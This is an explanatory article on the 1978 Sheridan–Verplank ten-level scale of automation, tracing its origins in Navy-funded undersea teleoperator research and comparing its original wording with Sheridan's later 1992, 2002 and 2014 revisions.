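# The 1978 Sheridan–Verplank Ten-Level Automation Scale: How It Spread and How Its Wording Changed

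## The Navy-funded report and the problem it addressed

The Sheridan–Verplank scale describes ten levels of automation, which are numbered ways for a human and a computer to divide a single decision. They range from the human deciding to the computer acting on its own without having to report what it did. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the US Navy funded their research on remotely operated undersea machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) presented the ten levels in a table.

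Researchers have since applied levels of automation outside undersea work, including to collision warnings in airliners and to photocopiers. Most of them encountered the scale in a shortened form, either in one of Sheridan's later books or in a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The shortened forms differ from the original and from each other, so the original is called the 1978 table here.

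### Teleoperators, supervisory control and function allocation

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and actuators that a person operates from a distance, such as an unmanned submarine with a camera and a mechanical arm, controlled from a ship above. In 1966 a teleoperator called CURV helped to recover a lost hydrogen bomb off Palomares, Spain. The bomb lay on a slope at the edge of an undersea canyon, with its parachute still attached and drifting in the current. The crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while attaching a marker and afterwards kept its distance, and CURV made the attachments and raised the bomb. Thurston Brooks later built a control system at MIT as Sheridan's student. In *Superman*, their 1979 account of that system, Brooks and Sheridan treat the recovery as the moment when unmanned vehicles came of age. By their count, more than 50 sophisticated remote vehicles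 were at work within a decade of it.

The simplest way to run a teleoperator is direct control, in which the operator moves a stick, the signal goes straight to the arm, and the camera picture comes straight back. Supervisory control puts a computer in between. The human sets goals for the computer, watches it and sometimes overrides it, while the computer directly controls the machine for periods of time. William Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed the idea in 1967 for work in deep space, where radio delays make direct control difficult. They modelled it on a human supervisor, who plans the work, teaches a subordinate how to do it, monitors the result, corrects it when it falls short, and otherwise lets the subordinate work independently.

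The undersea version uses two computers, one with the operator to help with planning and monitoring, and one on the vehicle. *Development of an Underwater Manipulator for Use on a Free-Swimming Unmanned Submersible* (Bosse and Heckman, 1980) describes an example from the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, which was cooperating with Sheridan's group. The operator specifies a trajectory, and the vehicle's computer breaks it down into primitive steps, such as raising the current to the motor behind the left stern thrusters. It keeps executing these steps while exchanging only occasional messages with the operator's computer.

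Deciding how much to give the computer is part of function allocation, the choice of which functions a human performs and which a machine performs. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three traditional approaches: give each function to whichever party does it better, automate everything that can be automated and leave people the rest, or allocate functions by cost. The best-known guide to the first approach is a list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951. It gives perception, improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment as human strengths, and speed, force, repetition and doing many things at once as machine strengths. Critics found the list too general and not quantitative enough.

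Inagaki objects that all three approaches fix the division of work permanently, when in practice it changes. Airline pilots usually handle navigation themselves at takeoff, often hand it to the automation in cruise, and may take part of it back for the descent. The 1978 table deals with a single decision, a smaller unit than a whole function, and lets both the human and the computer take part in it.

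### Why neither hand control nor autonomy would do

Offshore oil had created a great deal of work on the sea floor. US waters alone had about 7,000 miles of pipeline, and the Gulf of Mexico had gained more than 3,000 structures in roughly a decade. Bosse and Heckman point out that all of these needed routine inspection and repair. Advanced diving technology could get a diver to 1,000 feet, but the work was moving to 3,000 feet and beyond.

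Divers still outperformed teleoperators, working about four times as fast by Brooks and Sheridan's estimate. But commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate, and keeping a diver alive under pressure took more equipment at greater depths. In Brooks and Sheridan's cost estimates for underwater welding, an unmanned vehicle was the cheapest option per hour on the bottom below about 40 metres. They concede that a lower hourly cost doesn't save money if the job takes much longer. At a quarter of a diver's speed, the vehicle has to cost less than a quarter as much per hour to be cheaper overall. Crewed submersibles kept people out of the water but were still dangerous, and Brooks and Sheridan cite a survey of 39 emergencies, involving 22 submersibles, that endangered or killed people.

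When the operator works from the ship instead of inside the vehicle, the difficulty becomes communication. A cable carries plenty of information, but at great depth its weight and drag hamper the vehicle. Without a cable, signals have to travel as sound, which is slow and carries little information. Verplank calculated the resulting delay in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*. Let *T* be the time sound takes to travel one way, and *S* the time needed to send one picture. At about 5,000 feet, *T* is one second. Sending a coarse picture of 80,000 bits at 10,000 bits a second gives *S* = 8 seconds. The picture reaches the operator *T* + *S* seconds after the camera took it, and the operator's response takes another *T* to reach the vehicle. The vehicle therefore receives commands based on a view at least 2*T* + *S* = 10 seconds old. Since a new picture comes only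 every *S* seconds, the view can be as much as 2*T* + 2*S* = 18 seconds old.

Verplank then had an operator steer a simulated vehicle along two ridges under these same delays. With the pictures alone, the operator could keep track of a ridge only by moving very slowly, and one ridge, half the course, took about five minutes and 40 pictures. Verplank then added to the screen a moving symbol that showed where the vehicle should be, given the commands already sent. With the symbol, the whole course took three minutes and 23 pictures. The simulation had no currents and very simple vehicle dynamics, and Verplank called the results preliminary at best. He still concluded that, with these delays, manual control without such help was not feasible.

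In 1978 an untethered robot submersible could do little more than run a simple pre-programmed track or home in on a target. Many undersea jobs are different each time, and Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks wrote in a conference paper that year that nobody had a fully autonomous robot for such jobs or understood how to build one. They recommended adding modest computer aids to teleoperators and keeping the human for at least the higher-level planning and decisions. They expected computers to take over more of the work in time, but they thought this would put heavier demands on the functions left to people and increase the need for good interaction between human and computer.

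Supervisory control suited a bad link because a coded instruction can specify a lot of action in few bits. There was some evidence that it also helped over a good link. In laboratory trials with no time delay and good visibility, Brooks and Sheridan found that it could improve on every form of manual control they tried except one, in which the operator moves a replica of the arm and feels the forces on the real arm. The trials used representative marine tasks, such as retrieving tools and removing nuts. Bosse and Heckman predicted a larger advantage over a bad link, which is plausible, but the trials had not tested this.

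These are all reasons for using something between hand control and autonomy, but that includes a wide range of systems. One computer might fetch a tool on command, while another might pick the next job and start on it. The ten levels marked positions within that range.

### The report as a document

The National Technical Information Service (NTIS), which collects and distributes US government-sponsored research reports, lists Sheridan and Verplank's work as a 188-page technical report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, with accession number ADA057655. The work ran from March 15, 1977 to June 14, 1978 under contract N00014-77-C-0256. The abstract accurately describes the report as a review of human–machine interaction in the remote control of undersea vehicles. It covers the vehicles, the tasks, the relative roles of human and computer, control hardware, software and programming languages,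 operator performance, theoretical models and research needs. The abstract does not mention a ten-level scale; the nearest phrase is "degree of automation".

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy's research funding agency, sponsored the report. The catalogue entry does not name the sponsor, but Verplank acknowledges the report's contract number in a footnote to his display paper and identifies it as an ONR contract. Bosse and Heckman independently describe ONR as the sponsor of Sheridan's supervisory control research at MIT. The office responsible within ONR was probably Engineering Psychology Programs, since Brooks and Sheridan thank that office, and Gerald Malecki in it, for supporting and monitoring the related experiments.

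People sometimes call the report unpublished, which is true in the sense that it was neither a journal article nor a book. The foreword to the Office of Naval Research (ONR) handout *Psychological Sciences Division FY 1976 Programs* (1976), which covered the division that included Engineering Psychology, explains that technical reports went mostly to people already active in related programs. The reports gave them advance information without the long delays of journals. ONR expected its researchers to publish in the open literature afterwards, where the wider scientific community could criticise the work.

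But the report was always public. The same foreword directs readers to order technical reports from NTIS by their "AD number", and the MIT report has one. The NTIS online library now offers it as a PDF under ADA057655. At least one archive, the Data Library of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, also has a paper file labelled *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), dated July 15, 1978, in box 12, folder 6, which is open for research. Readers can check the original wording, though for decades this took more effort than consulting a book or journal.

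### The conference paper with almost the same title

The 1978 conference paper by Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks is easy to confuse with the report because it has nearly the same title, two of the same authors and the same subject. Some later writers have mistakenly cited it for the ten levels. Its discussion of the relative roles of human and computer includes a diagram of roles but no ten-level table.

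The diagram distinguishes between sharing control and trading it. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time. The computer can then extend what the human could achieve alone, or relieve the human by making the work easier. Inagaki, who takes the distinction from Sheridan's later work, gives power steering as an example of extending and a lane-keeping system that helps to turn the wheel as an example of relieving. In trading, the human hands a task over to the computer completely. The computer may back the human up, ready to take over if the person fails, or replace the human altogether. Control returns to the human when the human intervenes.

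SUPERMAN, the system Brooks was building, illustrates how an operator and a computer can trade control. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guides the arm to the nut and presses a button to hand control to the computer. The computer grips the nut, turns it half a revolution and pulls. If the arm meets more than a set force, the nut is still on the thread, so the computer moves the arm back, releases the nut and repeats the cycle. If the force is below the limit, the nut is free and control returns to the operator. At any point the operator can take over by pulling on the control stick, or stop everything with another button.

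The authors wrote that the scheme had no quantitative theory behind it and offered it as something that had helped them think. It also describes something different from the ten levels. "Replace" identifies who is doing the work, but not whether the computer needed approval before it started, whether the human had time to stop it, or whether anyone was told afterwards. Those differences distinguish the upper levels of the scale.

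A small change in the scale's wording can change the level a system is assigned. Inagaki credits the levels of automation to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978 but prints what he calls a simplified version, from Sheridan's 1992 book. He places an expert system that gives its user several possible diagnoses at level 2 or 3. He places one that gives only the likeliest diagnosis at level 4, along with the airliner system that orders pilots to climb to avoid a collision. In the list he prints, the computer narrows the options to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. If another version put the single suggestion one line higher or lower, the expert system that gives one diagnosis would get a different number, so a level is clear only when the version of the scale is also given.

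## The ten levels as the 1978 report set them out

In the 1978 table, the computer suggests a single option at level 3, one level earlier than in the list Inagaki prints. Later versions are usually ten short lines, mostly about what the computer does, but Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, describe the original as a three-page table with separate columns for the human and the computer. According to the table's title, it covered only decisions that people and computers make together, and only "for a single elemental decisive step". It is probably Table 8.2 in the report.

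Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, transcribe all ten level descriptions, citing pages 168–169 of the 188-page report. The wording below follows their transcription, and the account of the columns follows Johnson and colleagues. The transcription may not be word for word. At level 8, for instance, it uses "informs" for the computer reporting what it did, whereas Johnson and colleagues' adaptation uses "tells". Both articles give the same phrase for level 6, where the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it".

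### Columns, arrows and operations

The first column described the interaction in a sentence. The second listed what the human does, and the third what the computer does. Both used a small set of operations. Getting options means finding out which actions are possible, and selecting means choosing one. Approving means permitting an action the computer has selected. Starting means setting the action going, and telling means reporting afterwards what the computer did. The last operation, requesting, means that the human asks the computer for options and, at some levels, also for a selection or a report.

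Arrows between the two columns showed which operations depended on which. Johnson and colleagues print level 6 as an example, but add the reporting from level 8 so that one level shows every operation. Without that addition, the human first requests options and the computer gets them. The human then requests a selection, and the computer selects an action. Finally, the human approves and the computer starts. A one-column list of what the computer does leaves out how each of its steps follows from a human step.

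A level therefore covers one decision from beginning to end. The ten levels are not stages that a decision passes through, since a computer at level 6 still has to find the options and select one, as it does at level 4.

In the scale, only the human makes requests and only the computer tells. Johnson and colleagues infer that the human starts the exchange and has an implied duty to monitor it. That seems right for most of the scale, but level 10 is hard to fit to it because the computer decides whether to do the job at all.

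In this vocabulary, starting an action is different from carrying it out. SUPERMAN's operator presses a button to start the removal of a nut, and the computer does the turning and pulling. This distinction explains the wording of level 1.

### The ten descriptions

The ten descriptions, closely paraphrased, are:

| Level | Interaction between human and computer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. |
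| 2 | The computer helps by working out what the options are. |
| 3 | The computer helps to work out the options and suggests one, which the human is free to ignore. |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may do it or not. |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human early enough for the human to stop it. |
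| 7 | The computer does the whole job and informs the human of what it did. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports what it did only if the human explicitly asks. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the human. |
| 10 | The computer does the job if it decides that the job should be done, and then tells the human if it decides that the human should know. |

According to Johnson and colleagues, the human at level 1 handles the entire task without automation, by getting the options, selecting an action and starting it. Yet the report's description of that level ends with a computer carrying out the job. The two accounts are consistent if "automation" refers to the decision, the subject of the table's title. At level 1 the human makes the whole decision, but a machine may still do the work. For example, SUPERMAN's operator, who picks the nut and presses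 the button, is at level 1 for the decision to remove that nut.

Read strictly, this wording leaves out direct control, because there is no computer to hand the job to. Later lists in which the human takes all decisions and actions at level 1 describe direct control better. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), an article on information extraction, contains both versions. Its list, adapted from the 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, gives the human all decisions and actions at level 1, but its text describes the lowest levels as the human doing everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an entry in an online reference for petroleum engineers, also keeps the handover. At the first level of its revised eight-level scale, the human does the whole task except for the machine's actual operation.

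Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much the computer contributes to the choice. At level 2 it supplies options, and at level 3 it also recommends one. At level 4 it selects one, and the human may or may not act on it. The 1978 scale has no separate level for a computer that narrows the options to a few without recommending any, which is level 3 in the list Inagaki prints.

This changes the levels of some of his examples. He places an expert system that gives several possible diagnoses at level 2 or 3. Under the 1978 wording, it is at level 2 however short its list, unless it marks one diagnosis as the most likely, which moves it to level 3. A system that gives only the most likely diagnosis stays at level 4, as does the airliner system that orders pilots to climb.

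If the human does nothing, the computer doesn't act at level 5, where it needs approval, but does act at level 6, where the human has a veto. "Plenty of time" means that the warning must come early enough for the human to react. The later phrase "a restricted time to veto" limits the time without guaranteeing that it is long enough.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the operations include no "stop", although level 6 seems to require one, and they suspect an oversight. But their excerpt does include "approve action" among the human functions at level 6, so level 6 may differ from level 5 in its rule about when the computer can start. The computer could start at once if the human approved early, and otherwise wait for the time to run out. The list still has a gap, because a stop operation would be useful after the action had begun. SUPERMAN had a button for this, but the table's operations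 go straight from starting the action to reporting it.

From level 7 upwards the computer no longer needs the human's consent to act, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the human is informed. At level 7 the computer always tells the human what it did, and at level 8 it does so only if asked. At level 9, if the transcription is exact, the 1978 report has the computer decide *what* the human should be told, whereas later lists have it decide *whether* to inform the human. The 1978 wording is broader because it also covers a report that leaves something out. An operator who receives a partial report may not realise that anything is missing, which could be worse than receiving no report.

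At level 10 the computer also decides whether the job should be done at all. The descriptions of the lower levels take the job as given. Later lists instead describe a computer that acts autonomously, "ignoring the human". This differs from the 1978 table, in which a level 10 computer might decide to do nothing, or might do the job and give the human a full account of it.

### Choosing a grip on the seabed

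Suppose an arm on an undersea vehicle has to pick up a steel canister half-buried in silt on a slope. It could grip the canister by the handle on top, around the middle, or by a flange at the lower end. The handle is the easiest to reach, but it has corroded and might break, letting the canister roll away. The only decision is which grip to use. The computer favours the handle because it can't detect the corrosion, while an operator looking closely at the picture probably could.

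| Level | Who proposes a grip | Who decides | How the operator can prevent the grasp | What the operator is told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The computer lists three grips | The operator | By not starting the arm | The options, beforehand |
| 3 | The computer lists three and recommends the handle | The operator, who may pick another | By not starting the arm | The options and the recommendation, beforehand |
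| 4 | The computer selects the handle | The operator decides whether to act on the selection | By not starting the arm | The selection, beforehand |
| 5 | The computer selects the handle | The computer, subject to approval | By withholding approval | The selection, beforehand |
| 6 | The computer selects the handle | The computer, subject to veto | By objecting in time | The selection, beforehand |
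| 7 | The computer selects the handle | The computer | No way to prevent it | What the arm did, always |
| 8 | The computer selects the handle | The computer | No way to prevent it | What the arm did, if the operator asks |

The difference between levels 4 and 5 is small here. At both levels the computer has selected the handle, the arm will do the gripping, and the operator must take one step before it moves. A designer could use the same button for "start" and "approve". The difference is larger when the human carries out the action personally, as a pilot does after an order to climb.

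The step from level 5 to level 6 matters much more. If a fouled cable distracts the operator for a minute, the arm stays still at level 5, but at level 6 it grips the handle once the allowed time has passed, and the handle may break.

An untethered vehicle makes level 6 harder still, because the warning and the veto both have to travel through the water as sound. Verplank's figures for about 5,000 feet, *T* = 1 second for sound to travel one way and *S* = 8 seconds to send a coarse picture, give some idea of how much time would count as plenty. If the operator needs *d* seconds to judge the grip once the picture arrives, and the veto then takes another *T* to reach the vehicle, the arm must wait at least

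2*T* + *S* + *d* = 10 + *d* seconds

after taking the picture. With 15 seconds for judgment, that makes 25 seconds. A short coded message naming the grip takes almost no time to send, and with that alone the minimum falls to about 17 seconds, but the operator would then be judging from an older picture. A window of 10 seconds would give the operator no usable veto over a grip that had to be seen first, even though the system would nominally be at level 6.

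If the operator's message is lost, the arm does nothing at level 5 because it is still waiting for approval, but at level 6 it goes ahead with the grip that the operator has just vetoed.

Even at level 2, the computer can have considerable influence. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when one party can filter the options and the other has no independent way of knowing what they are. If the computer leaves the flange off its list and the picture is too coarse to show it, the operator will choose between the handle and the middle without knowing about a third grip that may be the best one.

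### Several variables in one order

The ten levels form a single sequence, but the steps between them change different things. At level 2, the computer takes over finding the options. It offers them without a preference at that level, and by level 4 it selects one. At level 5, it can carry out the action if the human approves. At level 6, it can act unless the human vetoes the action, and at level 7 the human has no veto. Levels 7 to 9 differ in when the computer tells the human what it did. At level 10, the computer also decides whether there is a job to do.

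The sequence is orderly in that each step moves something from the human to the computer, and no later level gives it back. A computer at level 6 can do everything that one at level 4 can do, and can also start the action if nobody objects.

This weakens one objection from Johnson and colleagues, who doubt that the levels are in order of increasing autonomy because getting options might give the computer more power than selecting one. That is a good reason not to rank the operations separately, but it doesn't undermine the order of the ten levels, because the computer gets the options at every level from 2 upwards. A computer at level 4 therefore has the power to select as well as whatever power comes from filtering the options.

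The order doesn't cover systems that fall between the listed levels. When the computer can start the action, there are three possible rules for permission (approval, veto or neither) and three for reporting (always, on request or at the computer's choice), which make nine combinations. The table specifies only three of them, at levels 7, 8 and 9, all with neither approval nor veto. The descriptions of levels 5 and 6 leave open whether the computer reports afterwards.

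Suppose one arm waits for approval before every grasp but afterwards reports only what its computer chooses to report. A second arm grasps without approval and always reports what it did. The second arm is at level 7 whether judged by permission or by reporting, but the first is at level 5 by permission and resembles level 9 by reporting. To say which arm is more automated, one must decide whether permission or reporting matters more, and that might depend on the job. Permission is probably more important for a fragile object. If the arm is making hundreds of similar grasps and the operator needs to find out why a few failed, full reports may be more useful than a chance to approve each one.

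Johnson and colleagues print an altered level 6 that combines the veto from the original level 6 with the reporting on request from level 8. This is one of the combinations that have no number in the original scale. The two features are compatible because permission and reporting are separate design choices.

Other arrangements have no obvious level. An operator might mark the two grips that look safe and let the computer choose one and carry it out. The human would get the options, as at level 1, while the computer would select and start the action, as it does much higher on the scale.

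A level number is also a poor guide to how capable the machine is. The arm needs the same skills at level 5 as at level 9, because at both it must find the possible grips, choose one and carry it out. The two levels differ only in permission and reporting. Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about their level 6. A machine at that level is fully autonomous in the sense that it can do all of the work itself, but has no autonomy in the sense that it acts only at the human's direction. Calling it semi-autonomous because six is near the middle of the scale obscures both facts.

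The steps also differ in size. Moving from level 4 to level 5 changes little for the seabed arm, but moving from level 6 to level 7 removes the operator's last chance to save the canister. An average level for a system that makes several decisions would therefore mean very little.

### What the authors claimed

The table's title limited it to a single elemental decisive step, but writers can easily overlook this limit when they assign one level to a whole machine. In SUPERMAN, for example, the operator decides which nut to remove and the computer only carries out that decision, which is level 1. But in the same job, the computer checks the force on the arm after each half-turn and decides whether the nut needs another. It makes this smaller decision without asking the operator, which puts it at level 7 or above. Johnson and colleagues observe that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous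 if the task is small enough.

Johnson and colleagues read the levels as a description of the design options Sheridan and Verplank saw, and as a way to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. A footnote to the table indicated that other variations were possible. This suggests that Sheridan and Verplank knew about combinations such as a veto with reporting on request, and it counts against reading the ten levels as a complete list.

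The descriptions contain no rule for choosing a level, and they don't rank a computer that acts alone above one that waits for approval. Johnson and colleagues note that people reproducing the condensed list often add the labels "low" and "high" at its ends. Tsamados and colleagues write that there is still no proper guidance on applying the levels to different contexts, even though organisations still use them to think about how advanced a system is.

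Sheridan was surprised by how widely the scale spread, writing that the published descriptions had "been taken more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues, who quote this remark, suspect that he was reacting to researchers who had extended a table about one decision to cover all the activity of complex systems, with whole teams of people and machines.

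## Sheridan's own rewritings, 1980 to 2002

Sheridan's 1992 book, *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*, reduced the three-page table to ten short lines. Approval stayed at level 5 and the veto at level 6, but only levels 5, 7 and 8 kept roughly their 1978 meanings. Sheridan later shortened the scale, probably to eight levels in his 2002 book, *Humans and Automation*, and to nine in a 2014 article.

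### Alienation, and a different kind of level

In 1980 Sheridan published "Computer Control and Human Alienation" in MIT's *Technology Review*. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, summarised it for air traffic controllers. According to this summary, computers had alienated their users, who often didn't understand how the automation worked or why it acted as it did, and so didn't quite trust it. The summary doesn't mention a scale of levels, but the complaint exposes a limit of the scale, because none of the ten levels requires the computer to explain its actions. At level 7, for example, the computer reports that the arm took the handle but doesn't explain why.

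*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) came out of a two-day workshop in Florida in February 1983, which Sheridan chaired for a committee of the US National Research Council. Its section "Levels of Control" describes two tiers of computers. The upper tier interprets the operator's commands and gives advice, and each computer on the lower tier runs a particular task. One operator with one upper computer can supervise many lower ones. These levels describe where the computing happens. They are easy to mistake for a version of the 1978 scale, but a system built this way could be at almost any level of that scale. The ten-level scale does not appear among the volume's four figures and two tables.

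The volume describes the human's part as a cycle of five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Intervening includes interrupting automatic control to stop one task and start another. The 1978 table did not include "stop" among its operations.

Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to enter and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the closing door. Judged only by whether it needs permission to act, the door belongs at level 7 or above, because it starts to close without approval. Yet the operator has all the control the job requires. Neither the 1978 level 6 nor its 1992 successor describes this case, because both put the human's chance to object before the action begins.

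Their other examples are also hard to rate with a single number per machine. In a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the emergency safeguards after a serious failure, and the operators take the follow-up actions. Operators handle less serious failures entirely themselves, so how much the computer decides depends on how serious the failure is.

### The 1992 list beside the 1978 table

Inagaki reprints the 1992 list in full. The table below keeps the linking words at the ends of the lines, because they affect the meaning.

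| Level | 1992 wording | Difference from 1978 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "The computer offers no assistance; human must do it all." | In 1978 the computer carried out what the human had decided |
| 2 | "The computer offers a complete set of action alternatives, and" | The set must now be complete |
| 3 | "narrows the selection down to a few, or" | New; in 1978 the computer already recommended one option at this level |
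| 4 | "suggests one, and" | In 1978 the computer selected an action, which the human might or might not do |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves, or" | Same rule |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution, or" | In 1978 the computer had to give ample warning |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans, or" | Same rule |
| 8 | "informs him after execution only if he asks, or" | Same rule |
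| 9 | "informs him after execution if it, the computer, decides to." | The computer decides whether to report; in 1978 it decided what to report |
| 10 | "The computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human." | In 1978 the computer decided whether to do the job, and might still report it |

The 1992 list drops the separate columns for human and computer functions and the arrows between them. One effect is that the computer offers options without the human having to request them. That suits a system like the airliner collision warning, which would be useless if it waited for a request. But the list doesn't distinguish such a system from one that gives advice only when consulted. At the second level of PetroWiki's eight-level list, the human still asks the computer to suggest options.

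A list of what the computer does also leaves out what the human does with the information. Sheridan recounts the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot, trying to descend faster, chose an autopilot mode that started a climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. Neither the two pilots nor the observer in the cockpit noticed the change, and the aircraft hit the seawall short of the runway. If the cockpit displayed the new mode, as the accident report's wording implies, the automation had informed the crew in the sense of level 7, but this did not help them. The 1978 human column had no entry for noticing a report either, but it did show that the human had a part at each level.

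#### Level 1

SUPERMAN is the kind of machine the scale came from, but the new level 1 leaves its operator with no obvious level in 1992. Choosing a nut for the computer to remove was level 1 in 1978. It no longer fits there because the human doesn't "do it all", since the computer does the turning and pulling. Level 2 doesn't fit because the computer offers no alternatives, and levels 5 to 9 are about carrying out a suggestion that the computer hasn't made.

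One could defend the classification by taking "no assistance" to mean no assistance with the decision, a reading faithful to the 1978 title. But someone who has only the 1992 list has no reason to read it that way. Giving a machine an order and letting it work out the movements is the most ordinary form of supervisory control, and the list omits it.

#### Levels 2 to 4

The main addition, the line about narrowing the selection, is useful because whoever narrows the options has some power over the choice.

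Trimming the options is also useful because, as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, a supervisor may be unable to take in everything relevant to a decision. They recommend that the system provide all the information appropriate to the decision "but no more". They would also have the computer suggest courses of action, or at least set out the likely results of each. None of the ten levels includes these results, though an operator choosing between a corroded handle and an awkward flange would probably find them more useful than a shorter list.

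Trimming is riskier when people trust the computer too much. The 1984 volume cites a 1982 experiment by Wood in which relative novices could do a task themselves or leave it to a computer algorithm. Some chose the algorithm even though they had evidence showing they were better and faster at the task. They seem unlikely to look for an option that the computer has removed.

The word "complete" makes level 2 hard to meet, however. Suppose the computer on the seabed doesn't recognise the flange as something it could grip, and offers only the handle and the middle. The set is incomplete, so it falls short of level 2, but the computer hasn't narrowed the options down either, because it never had the flange as an option. The 1978 wording, in which the computer helps to work out the options, fits this case better.

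The 1992 list merges the old levels 3 and 4 into "suggests one" to make room for a level at which the computer narrows the options. The merger seems to lose little, since the two 1978 levels differed mostly in how firmly the computer put its choice forward.

#### Level 6

The 1978 phrase set a minimum for the warning time, and the 1992 phrase sets a maximum. A workable veto needs both. If the operator needs a time *r* to receive the warning, judge it and reply, and the action must start within a time *m* to be of any use, then the waiting time *w* has to satisfy

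*r* ≤ *w* ≤ *m*.

"Plenty of time" expresses the left-hand condition and "a restricted time" the right-hand one. When *r* is larger than *m*, as it could easily be for an untethered vehicle at 5,000 feet, no waiting time satisfies both conditions and the designer must choose another level. The 1978 wording rules out level 6 in that case, but the 1992 wording allows it even though nobody could use the veto.

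Sheridan appears to have still cared about the minimum. His 2014 article uses the "restricted time" wording in its list, but he also considers a controller who gets an automatic alert about two aircraft on converging paths. The controller has to drop an unrelated task, look at the situation, understand it, decide, and reach the aircraft by radio. Sheridan asks whether there will be enough time for this, and warns that recovering control can take much longer than designers expect.

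#### Levels 9 and 10

"Ignoring the human" could mean that the computer tells the human nothing, or that it disregards anything the human tells it. A machine that works silently but stops when told to is much safer than one that sends full reports but can't be stopped.

The 1978 level 10 implied neither. On the stronger reading of the 1992 line, level 10 isn't supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the human must be able to set its subgoals. The line may still belong on the scale, since a scale can reasonably include an endpoint that its author wouldn't build, and level 1, with no computer assistance, isn't supervisory control either.

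### Ten lines that share their verbs

The 1992 list looks like ten separate descriptions, but lines 2 to 9 form a single sentence. Only lines 1 and 10 stand alone. In Inagaki's reprint, lines 3 to 9 are indented under line 2, all by the same amount, so the layout doesn't show which line continues which. The words do, mostly. Line 5 has the computer execute "that suggestion", and only line 4 contains a suggestion, so line 5 must continue line 4. Lines 6 to 9 are alternatives to line 5. With the brackets put in, the sentence has this structure:

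2 and (3 or (4 and (5 or 6 or 7 or 8 or 9)))

Readers have to follow the sentence from line 2 to find out what happens at a given level. At level 5, for example, the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, suggests one, and executes it if the human approves.

Line 6 of the 1992 version gives the human time to veto but doesn't mention telling the human what the computer is about to do, which was the main purpose of the level in 1978. In the full 1992 sentence, the warning comes from line 4, where the computer suggests the action before the waiting time begins. Anyone who copies line 6 alone loses that warning. An arm that silently waited ten seconds and then grasped the canister would satisfy the copied line, as long as there was a veto button.

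Lines 8 and 9 depend even more on earlier wording. Neither has a verb for carrying out the action, so readers must supply "executes automatically" from line 7. The two lines replace only the part about informing the human, and only the phrase "after execution" indicates that the computer has acted.

Later copies sometimes lose that clue as well. The list in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations*, adapted from the 2000 paper, gives every line its own subject, which makes the lines look independent. Its level 8 reads, in full, "The computer informs the human only if asked." That would also describe a digital thermometer that lights up when someone presses a button. The line leaves out that the computer has already chosen an action and carried it out without consent, which is why the level is so near the top.

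The running sentence also makes some lines inherit words that don't suit them. Read literally, a level 7 computer offers the human a complete set of alternatives, suggests one, and then executes it without waiting for a reply. There is no obvious reason to build such a system. The 1978 description, in which the computer does the whole job and then reports, is simpler and probably closer to what Sheridan meant in 1992.

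In practice, users of the scale have followed the looser reading. Inagaki sensibly puts the airliner collision warning at level 4, treating line 4 as if it stood alone. On the strict reading, the warning would not qualify even for level 2, because it never shows the pilots a complete set of alternatives.

The same warning shows why a time limit isn't enough to make a system level 6. Pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds. A level 6 system would start the manoeuvre itself when the time ran out, but this one can't fly the aircraft, so nothing happens if the pilots don't act.

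### Nine levels, and probably eight

Sheridan's 2014 list removes most of these difficulties. At levels 7 to 9, each line now has the computer choose and execute a method, so a reader can copy any of them without losing the action. Level 5 still refers back to "that recommendation", and level 6 still doesn't mention a warning.

Three other changes affect the meaning. At level 2 the computer suggests "many" ways to do the task instead of a complete set, which is easier to achieve. At level 3 it prioritises the alternatives instead of narrowing them down. The human can still see the lowest-ranked option, so the 2014 level 3 gives the computer less power over the choice than the 1992 one. Finally, the level at which the computer decides whether to report is gone, so the list goes directly from informing on request, at level 8, to ignoring the human, at level 9. In that position, "ignores" probably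 means that the computer doesn't report at all.

The computer also has less to decide at the top of the scale. In 1978 it decided whether the job should be done, and the 1992 phrase "decides everything" might include that. In 2014 it only chooses a method, so somebody else has presumably set the task. But the scale now describes "the task", which could be almost any size, instead of a single decisive step.

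The 2002 list is harder to reconstruct. It has eight lines instead of ten, and the count alone doesn't show which lines were removed or merged. The most likely candidates are the line between offering options and recommending one, and the line about reporting at the computer's discretion, which Sheridan also dropped in 2014. The last column of the table shows where the remaining steps would fall in that case. Because this is an inference, anyone citing a 2002 level by number should check it against the book.

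| Step | 1978 | 1992 | 2014 (nine levels) | Eight levels (inferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer first recommends a single option | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Approval | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Veto | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
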